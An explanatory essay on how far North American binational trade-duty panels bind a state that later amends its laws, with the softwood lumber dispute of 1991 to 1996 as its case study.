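# Whether external adjudication can bind a state that later amends the rules it applies

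## What it means for an outside ruling to bind a state under its own law

External adjudication is the decision of a dispute by a body that the judged party does not control. In disputes between states, that body usually applies international rules. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, for example, compares a country's conduct with agreements that every member has accepted. A few bodies with some or all of their members from outside the state instead judge the state's agencies by its own statutes, which its legislature can amend after the state loses. The value of such a ruling depends on exactly what it binds.

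The main example is North America's binational panels, in which five experts from two countries review a trade-duty decision in place of the importing country's courts. The panels began with the US–Canada free trade agreement of 1989. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) extended them to Mexico in 1994, and its successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), kept them. In July 2026 the United States declined to renew the USMCA for another 16 years, but Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) confirms that the agreement stays in effect until 2036 unless a party withdraws on six months' notice.

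### Why states let outsiders apply domestic law

In the talks of the 1980s, Canada wanted an exemption from US antidumping and countervailing duties, which the United States charges on imports it considers unfairly priced or subsidized. Those duties had repeatedly hit Canadian exports, especially softwood lumber. Sinclair (2018), in *Saving NAFTA Chapter 19*, recounts that Canada's chief negotiator walked out in frustration and that the United States still refused the exemption. The US treasury secretary, James Baker, then offered a compromise. US duty law would still apply in full to Canadian goods, but a binational panel could check whether US agencies had applied it correctly.

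Canadians distrusted both the US agencies that decided on duties and the US courts that reviewed those decisions. Former negotiators and officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, that Canadian producers thought political pressure inclined US officials toward the US companies asking for duties. GAO's *U.S.-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (1995) records this as a main Canadian motive. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Whither NAFTA Part VII* (2018) says Canada was also reportedly frustrated that US courts, following the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, deferred to the agencies' own reading of the statutes. Louise Barrington, a trade arbitrator quoted in the Canadian Bar Association's *Chapter 19 again*, says parties to trade deals like arbitration because they do not trust the other side's courts.

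Canada got panels in place of US courts, but the United States kept control of the law the panels applied. It could amend its trade laws without Canadian consent, as Sinclair notes, and an amendment that named Canada would apply to Canadian goods. US negotiators also expected the panels to review cases much as a US court would. GAO concluded that the compromise left the underlying dispute over trade-duty laws unresolved, and that seems right.

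How much a different judge can change depends partly on the standard of review, which is how much a reviewer must defer to the original decision-maker. Panels let Canada avoid the US courts, but they had to apply the same standard those courts did. Under it, an agency's decision stands unless it lacks substantial evidence in the record or conflicts with the law, and the reviewer may not reweigh the evidence or replace one reasonable view with another. "Substantial evidence" leaves room for judgment, and participants told GAO that even US judges applied the standard unevenly. GAO also found that panels sent cases back to the agencies more often than the US trade court did. But with only 15 reviews of US decisions completed by September 1994, it could not tell whether panels were reading US law differently or hearing different cases.

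### How the United States sets a duty

An antidumping duty is an extra import duty on goods sold abroad below their home price or cost, and a countervailing duty is one meant to offset a foreign subsidy. A case normally starts when a US industry petitions both the Department of Commerce ("Commerce"), which decides whether the imports are dumped or subsidized and sets the duty rate, and the International Trade Commission (ITC), which decides whether they injure or threaten a US industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* (2024), the ITC normally makes a preliminary injury finding within 45 days, Commerce makes a preliminary finding on dumping or subsidy, and if both are positive, customs begins to collect cash deposits or bonds from importers. If both agencies' final findings are also positive, Commerce issues a duty order and the deposits continue. The deposit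 is only an estimate, because under the US system, which the regulation in the eCFR's *Assessment of antidumping and countervailing duties* calls "retrospective", Commerce normally calculates the actual duty after the goods have arrived. Once a year, an interested party may ask for a review of the order. Commerce then calculates what importers owed for the period, and customs refunds the excess or collects the shortfall, with interest. If nobody asks, the deposit generally becomes the duty. At least every five years, both agencies must also consider whether ending the order would bring back the dumping or subsidy and the injury.

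According to the Congressional Research Service, $18.2 billion of imports fell under such orders in fiscal year 2020, and customs assessed about $1.8 billion in deposits. Importers pay these deposits before the final duty is set, so an exporter's successful appeal can produce a refund. But an order remains in force through separate annual decisions, and an exporter who wins an appeal against one may face the same reasoning in the next.

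### Three things a ruling may bind

Lawyers use "bind" for at least three effects. A ruling may settle the result in one case, such as the duty owed on particular goods for a particular period. It may settle the answer to the same question in later cases. Or it may prevent the state from changing the rule itself. A state can comply fully with the result in one case and still depart from the ruling in later cases or amend the rule.

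When a panel finds an error, it issues a remand, which sends the decision back to the losing agency to redo in line with the ruling. The panel cannot write the new decision itself. If the agency had too little evidence, it may find more, or explain itself better, and arrive at the same rate. If it misread the statute, better evidence will not help, and it can return to the old rate only on a different legal ground or under a different statute.

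In a hypothetical case, a simplified statute defines a subsidy as a payment of money by a government. A foreign government sells cheap gas to its tile makers. Commerce treats the discount as a subsidy and sets a 10% duty. Over a year, importers bring in $50 million of tiles and deposit $5 million in duties. A panel then holds that a discount is not a payment of money and remands the decision. Commerce recalculates the subsidy at zero, the duty order ends, and customs refunds the $5 million with interest. In response, the legislature redefines a subsidy to include anything a government sells below the market price, for all goods imported from then on. US tile makers file a new petition. A year after the refund, a new 10% duty takes effect, and importers again deposit $5 million a year.

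If trade held steady, the ruling was worth $10 million plus interest, counting the refund and the $5 million that importers did not have to pay during the year without a duty. It also meant that the legislature had to pass a law, which takes time and can fail. It did not protect the tile makers from a duty on cheap gas. In a real case of this kind, Congress changed the US definition of a subsidy in 1994 after the United States lost a dispute over Canadian lumber.

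The same ruling would carry little weight in later cases even if the legislature left the law unchanged. A decision of the US appeals court for trade cases guides the judges below it in later cases. A panel decision binds the two countries only for the agency decision under review, and GAO notes that it would not serve as precedent for other US cases. A legislature can also change the law after an ordinary court ruling, including one that a US company wins against its own government. But the US company can take part in the politics that produce the change, while a foreign exporter mostly cannot.

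Bodies other than Congress can also change the rule. Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *U.S Trade Remedy Law* (2008) traces changes in US antidumping practice since 2000 to new statutes, agency policy reviews, court decisions, WTO rulings and individual cases. One change concerned how Commerce treats a foreign producer's home-market sales to its own affiliates, which affect the home price it uses as a benchmark. Commerce used to count those sales if their prices averaged at least 99.5% of what unaffiliated customers paid. After a 2002 WTO decision against this test, Commerce took public comments and adopted a band of 98% to 102%, with no vote in Congress. The WTO also ruled against part of the formula for exporters Commerce had not examined individually, but that formula was in the statute, and the administration had spent several years consulting Congress about an amendment.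 An agency can therefore replace its own method fairly quickly, whether to comply with a ruling or to get around it, while changing a statute requires a majority in Congress.

### Which version of the rules the reviewer applies

Whether the second tile duty would survive another appeal depends on the clause that specifies which law the reviewer applies. Under a moving reference, the reviewer applies the rules as amended. For example, chapter 10 of the USMCA, as given in the International Trade Administration's *Trade Remedies*, covers each country's duty statutes "as those statutes may be amended from time to time", and the standard of review changes with them. A panel under such a clause would apply the new definition, which covers cheap gas, and uphold the second duty.

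Under a fixed reference, the reviewer applies the rules as they stood on a stated date. If that date fell before the amendment, the panel would annul the second duty for the same reason as the first. The ruling's reasoning carries over to later cases because the applicable rule stays the same. Some investment contracts fix the law at signing in this way. The state then cannot correct an outdated or badly drafted rule as it applies to the protected party.

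The dates an amendment covers matter as much. The tile amendment was prospective, so it governed only later imports and the refund was safe. A retroactive amendment also governs events or cases already begun. If, while the case was on remand, the legislature had backdated its definition to before the first petition, Commerce could have confirmed the original 10% and customs could have kept the $5 million, even though the exporters had won the argument. A moving reference does not always settle this, because "as amended" can mean the law on the day the goods arrived, the day the agency decided or the day the panel rules, and a losing state has an interest in the latest date.

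A reviewer may also apply an outside standard, such as a treaty, that the reviewed party cannot amend alone. The reviewer then decides whether the legislature was allowed to adopt the new definition at all. If a treaty barred duties on cheap gas, the second duty would violate it despite the amendment. An agreement can combine outside standards with domestic law, and the USMCA chapter attaches some treaty conditions to amendments. However, a state may still be able to leave a treaty that it cannot amend alone.

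### Duties under international law and effects in domestic courts

A long-standing rule, set out in Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), bars a party from relying on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, including after it loses a case. The only exception, in Article 46, covers a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule about who may conclude treaties. The United States has signed the Convention without ratifying it, but the principle does not depend on ratification. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, included it in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which conduct that is wrongful internationally stays wrongful even if domestic law permits it.

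Article 27 gives the tile makers limited help, because it protects the panel's decision much better than the reasoning behind it. It stops a state from using domestic law to excuse a breach, so there has to be a breach first. The International Law Commission's commentary explains that when an international rule requires a state to follow its own law, that law becomes part of the international standard, "conditionally or unconditionally". If the treaty requires only that the state apply its duty law correctly, as amended, the state can change the law and still comply by applying the new version correctly. Refusing to pay the refund would still be a breach, because the treaty makes the panel's decision binding for that case, and a new statute would be no defense.

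A state can also have a duty under international law that its own courts will not enforce. The leading US case is *Medellin v. Texas*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2008. The International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States in *Avena*, a case Mexico brought over its nationals on death row in US prisons. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an obligation for the United States under international law. But it held that state courts did not have to apply the ruling as domestic law, because none of the relevant treaties made it domestic law on its own and Congress had not passed a statute to do so.

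In *Chapter 19 Should Not be Given Up in NAFTA Renegotiations*, an argument for keeping the panels, Konrad von Finckenstein stresses that the US agency must apply a panel's decision and that US courts will enforce it if the agency does not. The winner of an ordinary dispute between states may be left with retaliation, which can hurt the retaliating country and does little for the industry that complained. Sinclair, who is much less enthusiastic about the panels' value to Canada, agrees that a panel ruling binds the agency much as a court's would, while a WTO ruling has no direct force in domestic law. A WTO ruling on US duties applies rules that Congress cannot amend, but an importer gets no money from it unless Congress or Commerce acts. A panel ruling can get the importer a refund because it is a ruling on US law, but Congress can amend that law.

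## How North American binational panels work and what their treaty says about amendments

The binational panels began as a temporary measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998), the Canada–US agreement of 1988 gave them up to seven years while the two governments tried to write common rules on subsidies and unfair pricing. The governments never agreed on those rules. NAFTA made the panels permanent, and the USMCA kept them, along with a commitment to keep consulting about a substitute.

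The panel provisions have changed little since the 1988 agreement. Moyer, a former general counsel of Commerce who had argued before several of the early panels, wrote in *Chapter 19 of the NAFTA* (1993) that NAFTA copied them "without significant change". The NAFTA articles published by the International Trade Administration are also very close to those in chapter 10 of the USMCA, and the four most relevant here differ mainly in their numbering.

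| Subject | NAFTA | USMCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A country's right to keep and amend its duty laws | 1902 | 10.10 |
| Review of an amendment | 1903 | 10.11 |
| Review of a duty decision | 1904 | 10.12 |
| Domestic law that obstructs the panels | 1905 | 10.13 |

### How a review runs

A review can start once Commerce or the ITC publishes a final determination. Final determinations include the results of the annual reviews that set actual duties, and Commerce's rulings on whether a product falls under an existing order. Either government then has 30 days to request a panel. A company that could have sued in the importing country's courts can require its government to make the request, so a Canadian sawmill does not need the Canadian government to agree with it. A request takes the dispute out of the importing country's courts, and Article 10.12 forbids countries from allowing appeals from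 panels to their courts. If neither government requests a panel in time, the case can go to court, which in the United States means the Court of International Trade, a specialist court for customs and duty cases.

Each government picks two panelists within 30 days, normally from a standing roster of at least 75 citizens of the three countries. Each can reject up to four of the other's choices. The governments have until day 55 to agree on a fifth panelist, and if they fail, they draw lots to decide which of them chooses. Most of the panelists must be lawyers. If a government doesn't fill its seats in time, the missing panelists are chosen by lot from its own part of the roster.

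Panelists work from the administrative record, which contains the documents, transcripts and memoranda from the agency's proceeding. They apply the importing country's standard of review, which is the substantial evidence test for most US decisions, the grounds in Canada's Federal Court Act for Canadian duties, and Mexico's law on administrative litigation for Mexican duties.

The panel can uphold the agency's decision or remand it. If it remands, it sets a deadline no longer than the time the agency would have for a full investigation. The same panel then reviews the new decision if necessary, normally within 90 days, and can remand again if the agency has not fixed the problem. Each country must ensure that its refund procedures give effect to a final panel decision that a refund is due, with interest.

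The three governments designed the procedural rules to produce a decision within 315 days of the request:

- 30 days for the complaint
- 30 days for the agency to file its record
- 60 days for each side's main brief
- 15 days for replies
- up to 30 days to hold the hearing
- 90 days for the panel to write its decision

Remands come on top of this, and the chapter attaches no penalty to missing the target.

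A government that loses, but not a company, can ask for an extraordinary challenge committee of three judges or former judges, which has 90 days to decide. The government must show one of three things: that a panelist was guilty of serious misconduct, such as bias or a conflict of interest; that the panel seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure; or that the panel manifestly exceeded its powers, for example by failing to apply the right standard of review. It must also show that the problem materially affected the decision and threatens the integrity of the panel system. An ordinary mistake about US law does not meet that test, even if it costs a US industry a lot of money.

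Colares and Bohn, in *NAFTA's Double Standards of Review* (2007), counted six completed challenges. The United States brought all six, and each time the committee left the panel's decision standing. A US government that thinks a panel misread its statute is therefore unlikely to get the ruling overturned, and may prefer to ask Congress to change the statute.

### What a country may change

Article 10.12 refers to each country's duty statutes as amended over time. A panel also applies legislative history, regulations, administrative practice and court precedents, to the extent that a court in the importing country would rely on them. Congress, Commerce and the US courts can therefore each change what the next panel will apply. The same article makes a panel's decision binding only on the "particular matter" before it. In an annual review, that matter is the duty on one product for one period.

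Article 10.10 confirms that each country may change its duty law, but it sets four conditions for amending a statute:

- The amendment applies to another member's goods only if it names that country or the parties to the agreement.
- The amending country must notify the other country in writing, as far ahead of enactment as possible.
- If the other country asks, the two must consult before enactment.
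- The amendment, as it applies to the other country, must be consistent with WTO rules on trade, dumping and subsidies, and with the purpose of the USMCA and the chapter.

An amendment must name Canada or Mexico to apply to them, so legislators have to decide openly whether to include either country. US courts later enforced this rule against a law that did not name Canada. Notice and consultation let the other government lobby but not veto the amendment. Only the last condition limits what the amendment can contain.

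The reference to the treaty's purpose is hard to interpret. The article describes it as "fair and predictable conditions" for freer trade and "effective and fair disciplines on unfair trade practices". A government defending a tougher duty law can cite the words about unfair trade, and its opponent those about predictability. The WTO rules are more detailed, so panels would probably decide most disputes under them.

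None of the four conditions covers regulations, agency practice or court precedents. If a panel rejected a method that Commerce itself had chosen, Commerce could adopt a similar one by regulation, and Article 10.10 would not require it to name Canada or consult anyone. If a US court ruled that judges should defer more to Commerce, that ruling would also apply to the panels without notice to Canada. Congress has less freedom, because the treaty's definition of a duty statute includes provisions on judicial review and the standard of review. A statute requiring reviewers to defer more would have to meet all four conditions.

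### Asking a panel to review an amendment

Article 10.11 lets a country ask a panel for a declaratory opinion on an amendment that applies to its goods. The opinion states whether the amendment complies but does not strike it down. The panel can consider whether the amendment violates WTO rules or the treaty's purpose. It can also consider whether the amendment has the "function and effect of overturning a prior decision of a panel", but only in combination with one of those violations.

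The treaty's words about overturning a panel decision seem to give a winning exporter almost no added protection. An amendment is allowed if it respects WTO rules and the treaty's purpose and fails if it violates either, whether or not it reverses a panel ruling, and the remedies are the same. A finding that Congress had overturned a panel might embarrass the United States, but it would not give Canada any extra rights. Article 10.11 also gives the panel no power to rule on a failure to notify or consult.

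If the tile makers in the earlier example were Canadian, Canada would have to show that WTO rules do not allow duties on cheap gas, or that Congress's new definition of a subsidy defeats the purpose of the USMCA. It would not be enough to complain that Congress had changed the definition to undo the tile makers' victory.

Even if Canada won, the process could take about a year and a half. Forming a panel can take two months. The panel then has 90 days to issue an initial opinion, and an objection can add about six weeks. If the panel recommends changes to the amendment, the governments have 90 days to negotiate a solution. The amending country then has nine months to pass corrective legislation. Nothing in the article suspends the amendment in the meantime.

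If the legislature still has not acted and the governments have not settled, the complaining country can adopt comparable legislation, take equivalent executive action, or terminate the agreement with the other country on 60 days' notice. None of these would return money to the exporters. If Canada matched a US amendment, it could more easily put duties on US goods, which might please Canadian producers but would raise costs for Canadian buyers. Termination would be a bigger threat from the United States than from Canada, which sent 72% of its goods exports there in 2025, according to Financial Express' *What is holding up US-Canada trade deal?* (2026). These weak remedies may help explain why no government appears to have used the procedure.

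### Domestic law that blocks a panel

Article 10.13 protects the panel system itself. A country can complain that another member's domestic law has:

- prevented a panel from forming
- prevented it from reaching a final decision
- stopped its decision from taking effect in the case
- left exporters without review by an independent panel or court

Domestic law in this article includes the constitution, regulations and court decisions as well as statutes, so the article covers several kinds of legal change that Article 10.10 does not.

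If consultations fail within 45 days, the complaining country can ask for a special committee of three people from the roster of judges used for extraordinary challenges. If the committee upholds the complaint, the two governments have 60 days from its report to find a solution. After that, the complaining country may suspend panel review with the other country or withdraw other benefits under the USMCA. The other country can ask the committee to reconvene and decide whether the withdrawal of benefits is "manifestly excessive".

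For a country that wants panels to work, withdrawing trade benefits seems a more useful threat than suspending panel review. If Canada suspended panel review, the United States could do the same in return, and Canadian exporters would have to go back to the US courts.

If Congress passed a statute blocking an exporter's refund after a final panel decision, the statute would deny the decision "binding force and effect" under Article 10.13. The special committee would not need to decide whether the statute complied with WTO rules. A retroactive law passed while the case was still on remand would be harder to classify, because Commerce could argue that it was following both the panel and the statute, since the panel had interpreted an older version of the law.

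### Do panels decide cases as US courts would?

The design depends on panels reading US law roughly as a US court would. If panels are systematically tougher on US agencies, Congress has a better case for correcting them. GAO had too few decisions in 1995 to settle the question. Colares and Bohn had more, and concluded that panels did not follow the standard of review that the treaty requires. Both had worked on the US side of trade disputes, Colares for US industry interests and Bohn for the US lumber industry before NAFTA panels.

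Panels completed 42 reviews of US decisions between 1989 and 2005, and left the agency's result unchanged in 14 of them, or one-third. A study by Colares found that US courts upheld 68% of the duty decisions they reviewed. In 25 of the 42 panel cases, a duty rate fell or the panel's review overturned a finding of injury. Rates rose in only four cases, and in two of those, other rates fell. In the Court of International Trade, increases were about half as common as decreases.

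Colares and Bohn then broke 46 published cases into 339 separate claims and compared claims by US industries with claims by foreign producers, importers and governments. When they left out claims on which the agency itself had asked to redo its work, panels sided with the foreign interests on 119 of 253 claims (47%) and with US industries on 3 of 53 (6%). None of those three wins led to a lasting increase in duties. They concluded that panels applied strict scrutiny when exporters complained and almost complete deference when US industries did.

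Canadian agencies fared much better. Panels left the outcome unchanged in 17 of 24 published reviews of Canadian decisions, and most of the changes in the other seven were small. Canadian courts tend to defer to agencies more than US courts do, so panels may simply have been following Canadian law. Colares and Bohn accept that panels stayed close to Canadian judicial practice, but object that they did not stay close to US practice.

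Most academics who had studied the panels viewed them more favorably. Some argued that trade experts catch errors that judges miss, and others that US agencies and courts favor US producers. One piece of evidence for this bias was that Commerce found dumping in 97% of its investigations. Colares and Bohn replied that trade court judges work on such cases full time, while panelists fit them around other jobs. They also noted that companies tend not to file petitions they expect to lose, which raises the share that succeed. Canadian agencies also found dumping in almost every case, but panels did not scrutinize them as closely.

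Their explanation was partly political. Exports to the United States made up 27% of Canada's economy in 2005, while exports to Canada made up 1.7% of the US economy, so the Canadian government had more reason to choose panelists carefully and press its case. They also suspected that many US panelists disliked US duty laws. A 1995 study by John Mercury, which they cite, offers some evidence of national leanings. In four reviews of US decisions that produced dissents, the Canadian dissenter wanted stricter review. In five of seven such reviews of Canadian decisions, a US panelist would have overturned the Canadian agency.

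The gap between panels and courts looks real, but the evidence for two separate standards is weaker than it appears from the claim counts. The article gives no matching count of how often US industries win individual claims in US courts. Its statistical test treats every claim as independent, even though claims in the same case share a panel and a set of facts. US industries may also bring weaker claims because they have often already won a duty and are only asking for a higher one. Colares and Bohn concede that some unidentified factor might distinguish the Canadian cases. Moyer warned in 1993 against reading too much into win-loss tallies, since 23 of the first 31 panels had reviewed US decisions.

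Canada and the United States had agreed that panels would apply the law as a court would, so the courts are a reasonable benchmark. By that benchmark, the panels' higher reversal rate gave US industries grounds for complaint. The rate does not show whether the panels or the courts read the statute better, and Colares and Bohn did not try to decide whether the difference was good policy.

### The constitutional objections

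US critics also argued that the panels were unconstitutional. Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to the federal courts, and Congress had moved cases from a federal court to panels made up largely of private citizens, some of them foreign. The Appointments Clause has the president appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking officers. Critics argued that panelists had enough authority under US law to count as senior officers, yet the president appointed neither the US nor the Canadian panelists. Some added that due process requires at least some access to a judge.

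Defenders answered that Congress can let bodies other than courts decide disputes over benefits it created by statute, such as a duty on competing imports. They also compared panelists to the arbitrators the United States had accepted under earlier treaties, who were not US officers. Moyer argued that worries about one branch taking power from another had less force when Congress and the president had made the agreement together. The Congressional Research Service reported that most constitutional scholars who examined the plan in the 1980s thought it was sound.

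Three suits in the 1990s ended without a ruling on that question:

- Two trade associations sued in 1992 without having taken part in a panel case. A district court dismissed the suit in 1993 because only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could hear it.
- The Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, a US industry group, sued in the appeals court in 1994 after losing a panel case. It withdrew the suit in January 1995, after the two governments had begun talks on lumber.
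- The American Coalition for Competitive Trade sued in the same court in January 1997. The court dismissed the suit that November because the group had not taken part in a panel case and could not show that the panels had injured any of its members.

The lumber group had the best chance of a ruling, because it had been a party to a panel case.

Even a successful suit might have changed little, because the executive branch could have kept following panel decisions by choice. Congress had given the president the power to accept the decisions if a court struck the panel system down, and the president accepted all of them in advance when the 1988 agreement took effect. Commerce and the ITC would then still have had to carry them out, unless the court also struck down the president's power to accept them.

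### Where the system stands in late 2026

The panels still issue decisions, but very slowly. A review of lumber duties for 2017–2018 produced a decision only in July 2025. In *Canada opens new panel challenges against U.S. lumber duties*, an article for the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, Pollak (2026) reports that another lumber panel took nearly six years to send parts of Commerce's findings back. That is almost seven times the 315-day target, and the remand will add more time.

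The United States declined to renew the USMCA on July 1, 2026, so the treaty's future is also uncertain. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the country would keep negotiating over the agreement's "shortcomings" and US trade deficits with Canada and Mexico (Japan Today, *U.S. declines to extend North American trade deal*, 2026). The three countries will hold annual reviews until they agree on an extension or the agreement expires in 2036. The National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) confirms that the dispute settlement procedures remain unchanged for now. If panels keep taking six years, one requested after mid-2030 could still be reviewing its case when the agreement expires.

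The US lumber industry wants to abolish the panels, but Canada wants to keep the agreement and continues to file panel cases. On November 18, its prime minister, Mark Carney, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, reaffirmed their support for renewal, according to *Canada, Mexico Back USMCA Renewal In China Meeting* (McLoone, 2026). Carney also met President Trump that day, and the two agreed to keep negotiating. Talks between their governments had collapsed in August, and they had not signed a deal by December 2, according to *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (The Rio Times, 2026).

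The panels cannot review much of that dispute. They review antidumping and countervailing duties, but the United States imposed its 50% duties on Canadian wine, cement and other goods in August under a different law, which targets countries that discriminate against US trade. Those duties apply even to goods that qualify for USMCA benefits. The Trump administration has also put a 10% tariff on lumber, so a Canadian sawmill could win its panel case and still owe that tariff.

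Canada, several provinces and lumber producers nevertheless requested two new reviews on November 18, the last day of the 30-day window. The cases concern Commerce's subsidy and dumping decisions for 2024. Pollak reports that complaints are due on December 18. The panels would rule by late September 2027 if they met the 315-day target, or in late 2032 if they took as long as the six-year case.

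## Softwood lumber, 1991 to 1996: Congress redefines a subsidy after losing

Canadian provinces own much of the country's forest and charge companies a fee, called stumpage, to cut timber on it. US lumber producers have argued since the early 1980s that the fees are so low that they subsidize Canadian sawmills. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Canada supplied about a quarter of the lumber Americans used. In 1993 a binational panel ruled against US duties on this lumber. A year later Congress rewrote the definition of a subsidy, rejecting the panel's main legal argument.

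### Timber fees and log exports

Commerce had already reached two different conclusions about whether stumpage was a subsidy. Justice Gordon Hart, a Canadian judge who later reviewed the panel's decision, traces the history in the Extraordinary Challenge Committee's *Certain Softwood Lumber Products from Canada* (1994). In 1983, Commerce found that thousands of companies in 27 industries used public timber and that the provinces did not sell it at preferential rates, so it imposed no duty. In 1986, after a new petition from a coalition of US producers, it made a preliminary finding that stumpage was a subsidy, although the number and type of industries using the timber had not changed. Canada then agreed to put a 15% tax on its lumber exports, and Commerce dropped the case. After the provinces revised their fees over the next few years, Canada decided there was no longer any subsidy to offset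 and ended the agreement on October 4, 1991.

Commerce opened a new investigation that month without waiting for a petition. The US producers asked it to also investigate British Columbia's restrictions on log exports. The province had limited those exports for almost a century to build up its own lumber industry. The producers argued that the limits kept logs in the province and made them cheaper for local sawmills.

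In May 1992, Commerce set a final rate of 6.51%, down from a preliminary rate of 14.48% in March. Stumpage accounted for 2.91% and the log export limits for 3.60%. According to Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Commerce calculated stumpage rates of 5.95% for Ontario, 3.30% for British Columbia, 1.25% for Alberta and 0.01% for Quebec, then averaged them, weighted by each province's share of exports to the United States. The rate for the log export limits was 4.65% in British Columbia, or 3.60% when Commerce spread it over the whole country.

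The single rate covered lumber from all of Canada except the Atlantic provinces. Quebec lumber therefore faced a 6.51% duty even though Commerce had found almost no stumpage subsidy there, and more than half of that duty was meant to offset another province's log rules. In July the ITC found that Canadian imports were holding down US lumber prices, which was the last finding needed for a duty order.

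### What the panel required of Commerce

Canada, several provinces and the Canadian industry asked for a panel under the 1988 Canada–US agreement. On May 6, 1993, all five panelists voted to send the main stumpage findings back to Commerce.

Their first legal point concerned who received the subsidy. US law allowed a duty on a domestic subsidy only if it went to "a specific enterprise or industry, or group of enterprises or industries". Without that limit, as a US trade court had pointed out in 1983, Commerce could treat public highways and bridges as subsidies. Commerce's own proposed regulations listed four factors for deciding whether a subsidy was specific:

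- whether the government had acted to limit access to the program
- how many companies or industries used it
- whether some users dominated it or received disproportionately large benefits
- how much discretion the government used in handing out benefits

Commerce considered the factors in order and stopped once one of them indicated that the subsidy was specific. It found that the provinces had not limited access to public timber, then decided that the users, which it grouped into solid wood products and pulp and paper, were too few. Under this method, one factor could be enough to support a duty, but Commerce had to consider all four before it could find that a subsidy was not specific. The panel held that Commerce had to weigh all four factors and any other relevant evidence before deciding either way.

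The second point was whether low stumpage, the fee a province charges for its timber, distorted the lumber market. Suppose a log is worth $100 at the sawmill and costs $70 to cut and haul. A company can afford to cut the tree whether the province charges $10 or $30. The lower fee moves $20 from the province to the company, but it does not increase the supply of lumber or lower its price. The Canadian side submitted expert evidence that stumpage did not distort the market. If that was right, low fees did US producers little harm. But if low fees made it profitable to cut trees that companies would otherwise have left standing, output would rise and lumber prices would fall.

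Commerce said that the law prevented it from considering this evidence. The panel held that Commerce had to consider it, because US law let Commerce offset a practice only if it gave sawmills a competitive advantage. The panel also pointed out that Commerce itself had used a market-distortion argument to classify the log export limits as a subsidy. Commerce's defenders answered that the export limits were an indirect subsidy, so Commerce first had to show that they lowered log prices.

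The precedents supported both sides. In 1978 the Supreme Court had said that countervailing duties were meant to offset an "unfair competitive advantage". When Commerce declined in 1984 to apply the duty law to steel wire rod from communist Poland, it had itself defined a subsidy as an action that distorts the market. An appeals court accepted that reasoning two years later in *Georgetown Steel*. But the US government cited cases from 1979 and 1985 in which courts had rejected any need to measure a subsidy's effects. It also noted that Congress had written a competitive-benefit test into the rules on subsidized inputs but left it out of this provision.

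The statute did not mention market distortion, so the case depended largely on how far the panel had to defer to Commerce. The panel plausibly read the law as requiring distortion, but it is much less clear that Commerce's reading was unreasonable.

The panel held, by three votes to two, that Commerce could treat the log export limits as a subsidy, even though Commerce had not done so in the past. But the panel unanimously found Commerce's evidence about the limits' effect on log prices inadequate, and it rejected the finding that British Columbia's law reserved the benefit for specific industries.

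### A remand that raised the duty

Canadian exporters had won every vote on stumpage, but Commerce's new decision in September 1993 raised the duty rate from 6.51% to 11.54%. Commerce discussed all four factors this time and still thought that timber users were too few. It still denied that it had to show market distortion, but it reviewed the evidence as the panel had asked and concluded that stumpage did distort the market. It conceded that the log export limits were not specific on the face of the law, but found that they were specific in practice.

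Commerce also rejected an appeals court's statement, on which the panel had relied, that Commerce had to consider several factors. It said the court was "simply incorrect". Whether the statement bound Commerce was debatable, because the court had upheld Commerce's decision in that case and did not need to say what Commerce must do in others.

The panel issued its second decision on December 17, 1993, this time splitting 3–2 by nationality. The three Canadians held that Commerce had not explained why the number of timber users was too small, and had not proved that lumber producers dominated the use of public timber. They also found that it had not proved market distortion. They rejected the finding on log export limits mainly because it rested on the same reasoning about who benefited. They told Commerce to find that neither practice was specific, without giving it another chance to improve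 its explanation. Commerce complied in January 1994 while maintaining that it had been right, and the panel approved the result in February.

The two Americans, who had agreed with the Canadians about stumpage in May, now thought Commerce's choice of methods deserved more deference. They cited *Daewoo*, an appeals court decision from September 1993 about Korean television sets. A lower court had told Commerce to study who bore the cost of a Korean tax, and the appeals court held that Commerce did not have to. Canada replied that *Daewoo* concerned antidumping law and that the court had protected a method Commerce had used consistently for years, while Commerce had repeatedly changed its position on lumber.

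Even the dissenters found the majority's criticism of Commerce's evidence of market distortion persuasive. If the law had required such evidence, they would have asked Commerce for a better explanation instead of ending the case. The panelists therefore disagreed more about who should decide what counts as a subsidy than about whether Commerce had proved that stumpage affected the lumber market.

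A separate panel reviewed the ITC's finding that the imports hurt US producers and sent it back three times between July 1993 and July 1994. It rejected, for example, the idea that a large volume of imports was enough to show they had caused the harm. The duties might therefore have ended even if the subsidy panel had sided with Commerce, but the injury review closed without a final ruling because Commerce revoked the order first.

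### The challenge and Wilkey's dissent

In April 1994 the United States asked for an extraordinary challenge committee. It argued that the panel had ignored the US standard of review and that two of the Canadian panelists had failed to disclose relationships that might suggest bias. The committee of two Canadian judges and one American rejected the challenge two to one on August 3, again along national lines.

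The two Canadians gave somewhat different reasons. Hart thought the panel had interpreted US law correctly. Justice Herbert Morgan said that it was not the committee's job to decide that, and that it was enough for the panel to have made a conscientious attempt to apply US law. The committee's decision therefore kept the panel's ruling in place without settling whether an American court would have agreed with it.

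Hart also suggested that panels of trade experts would defer to Commerce less than judges did, and that the two governments must have intended this when they replaced the courts. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which requires panels to apply the same standard of review as the courts they replace.

The American, a retired federal appeals judge named Malcolm Wilkey, wrote that the panel's opinion "may violate more principles of appellate review of agency action" than any other he had read. The statute did not mention market distortion or specify how many factors Commerce had to weigh, and in Wilkey's view Congress had left Commerce to fill those gaps. He thought the panel could reject an unreasonable choice but not impose its own method.

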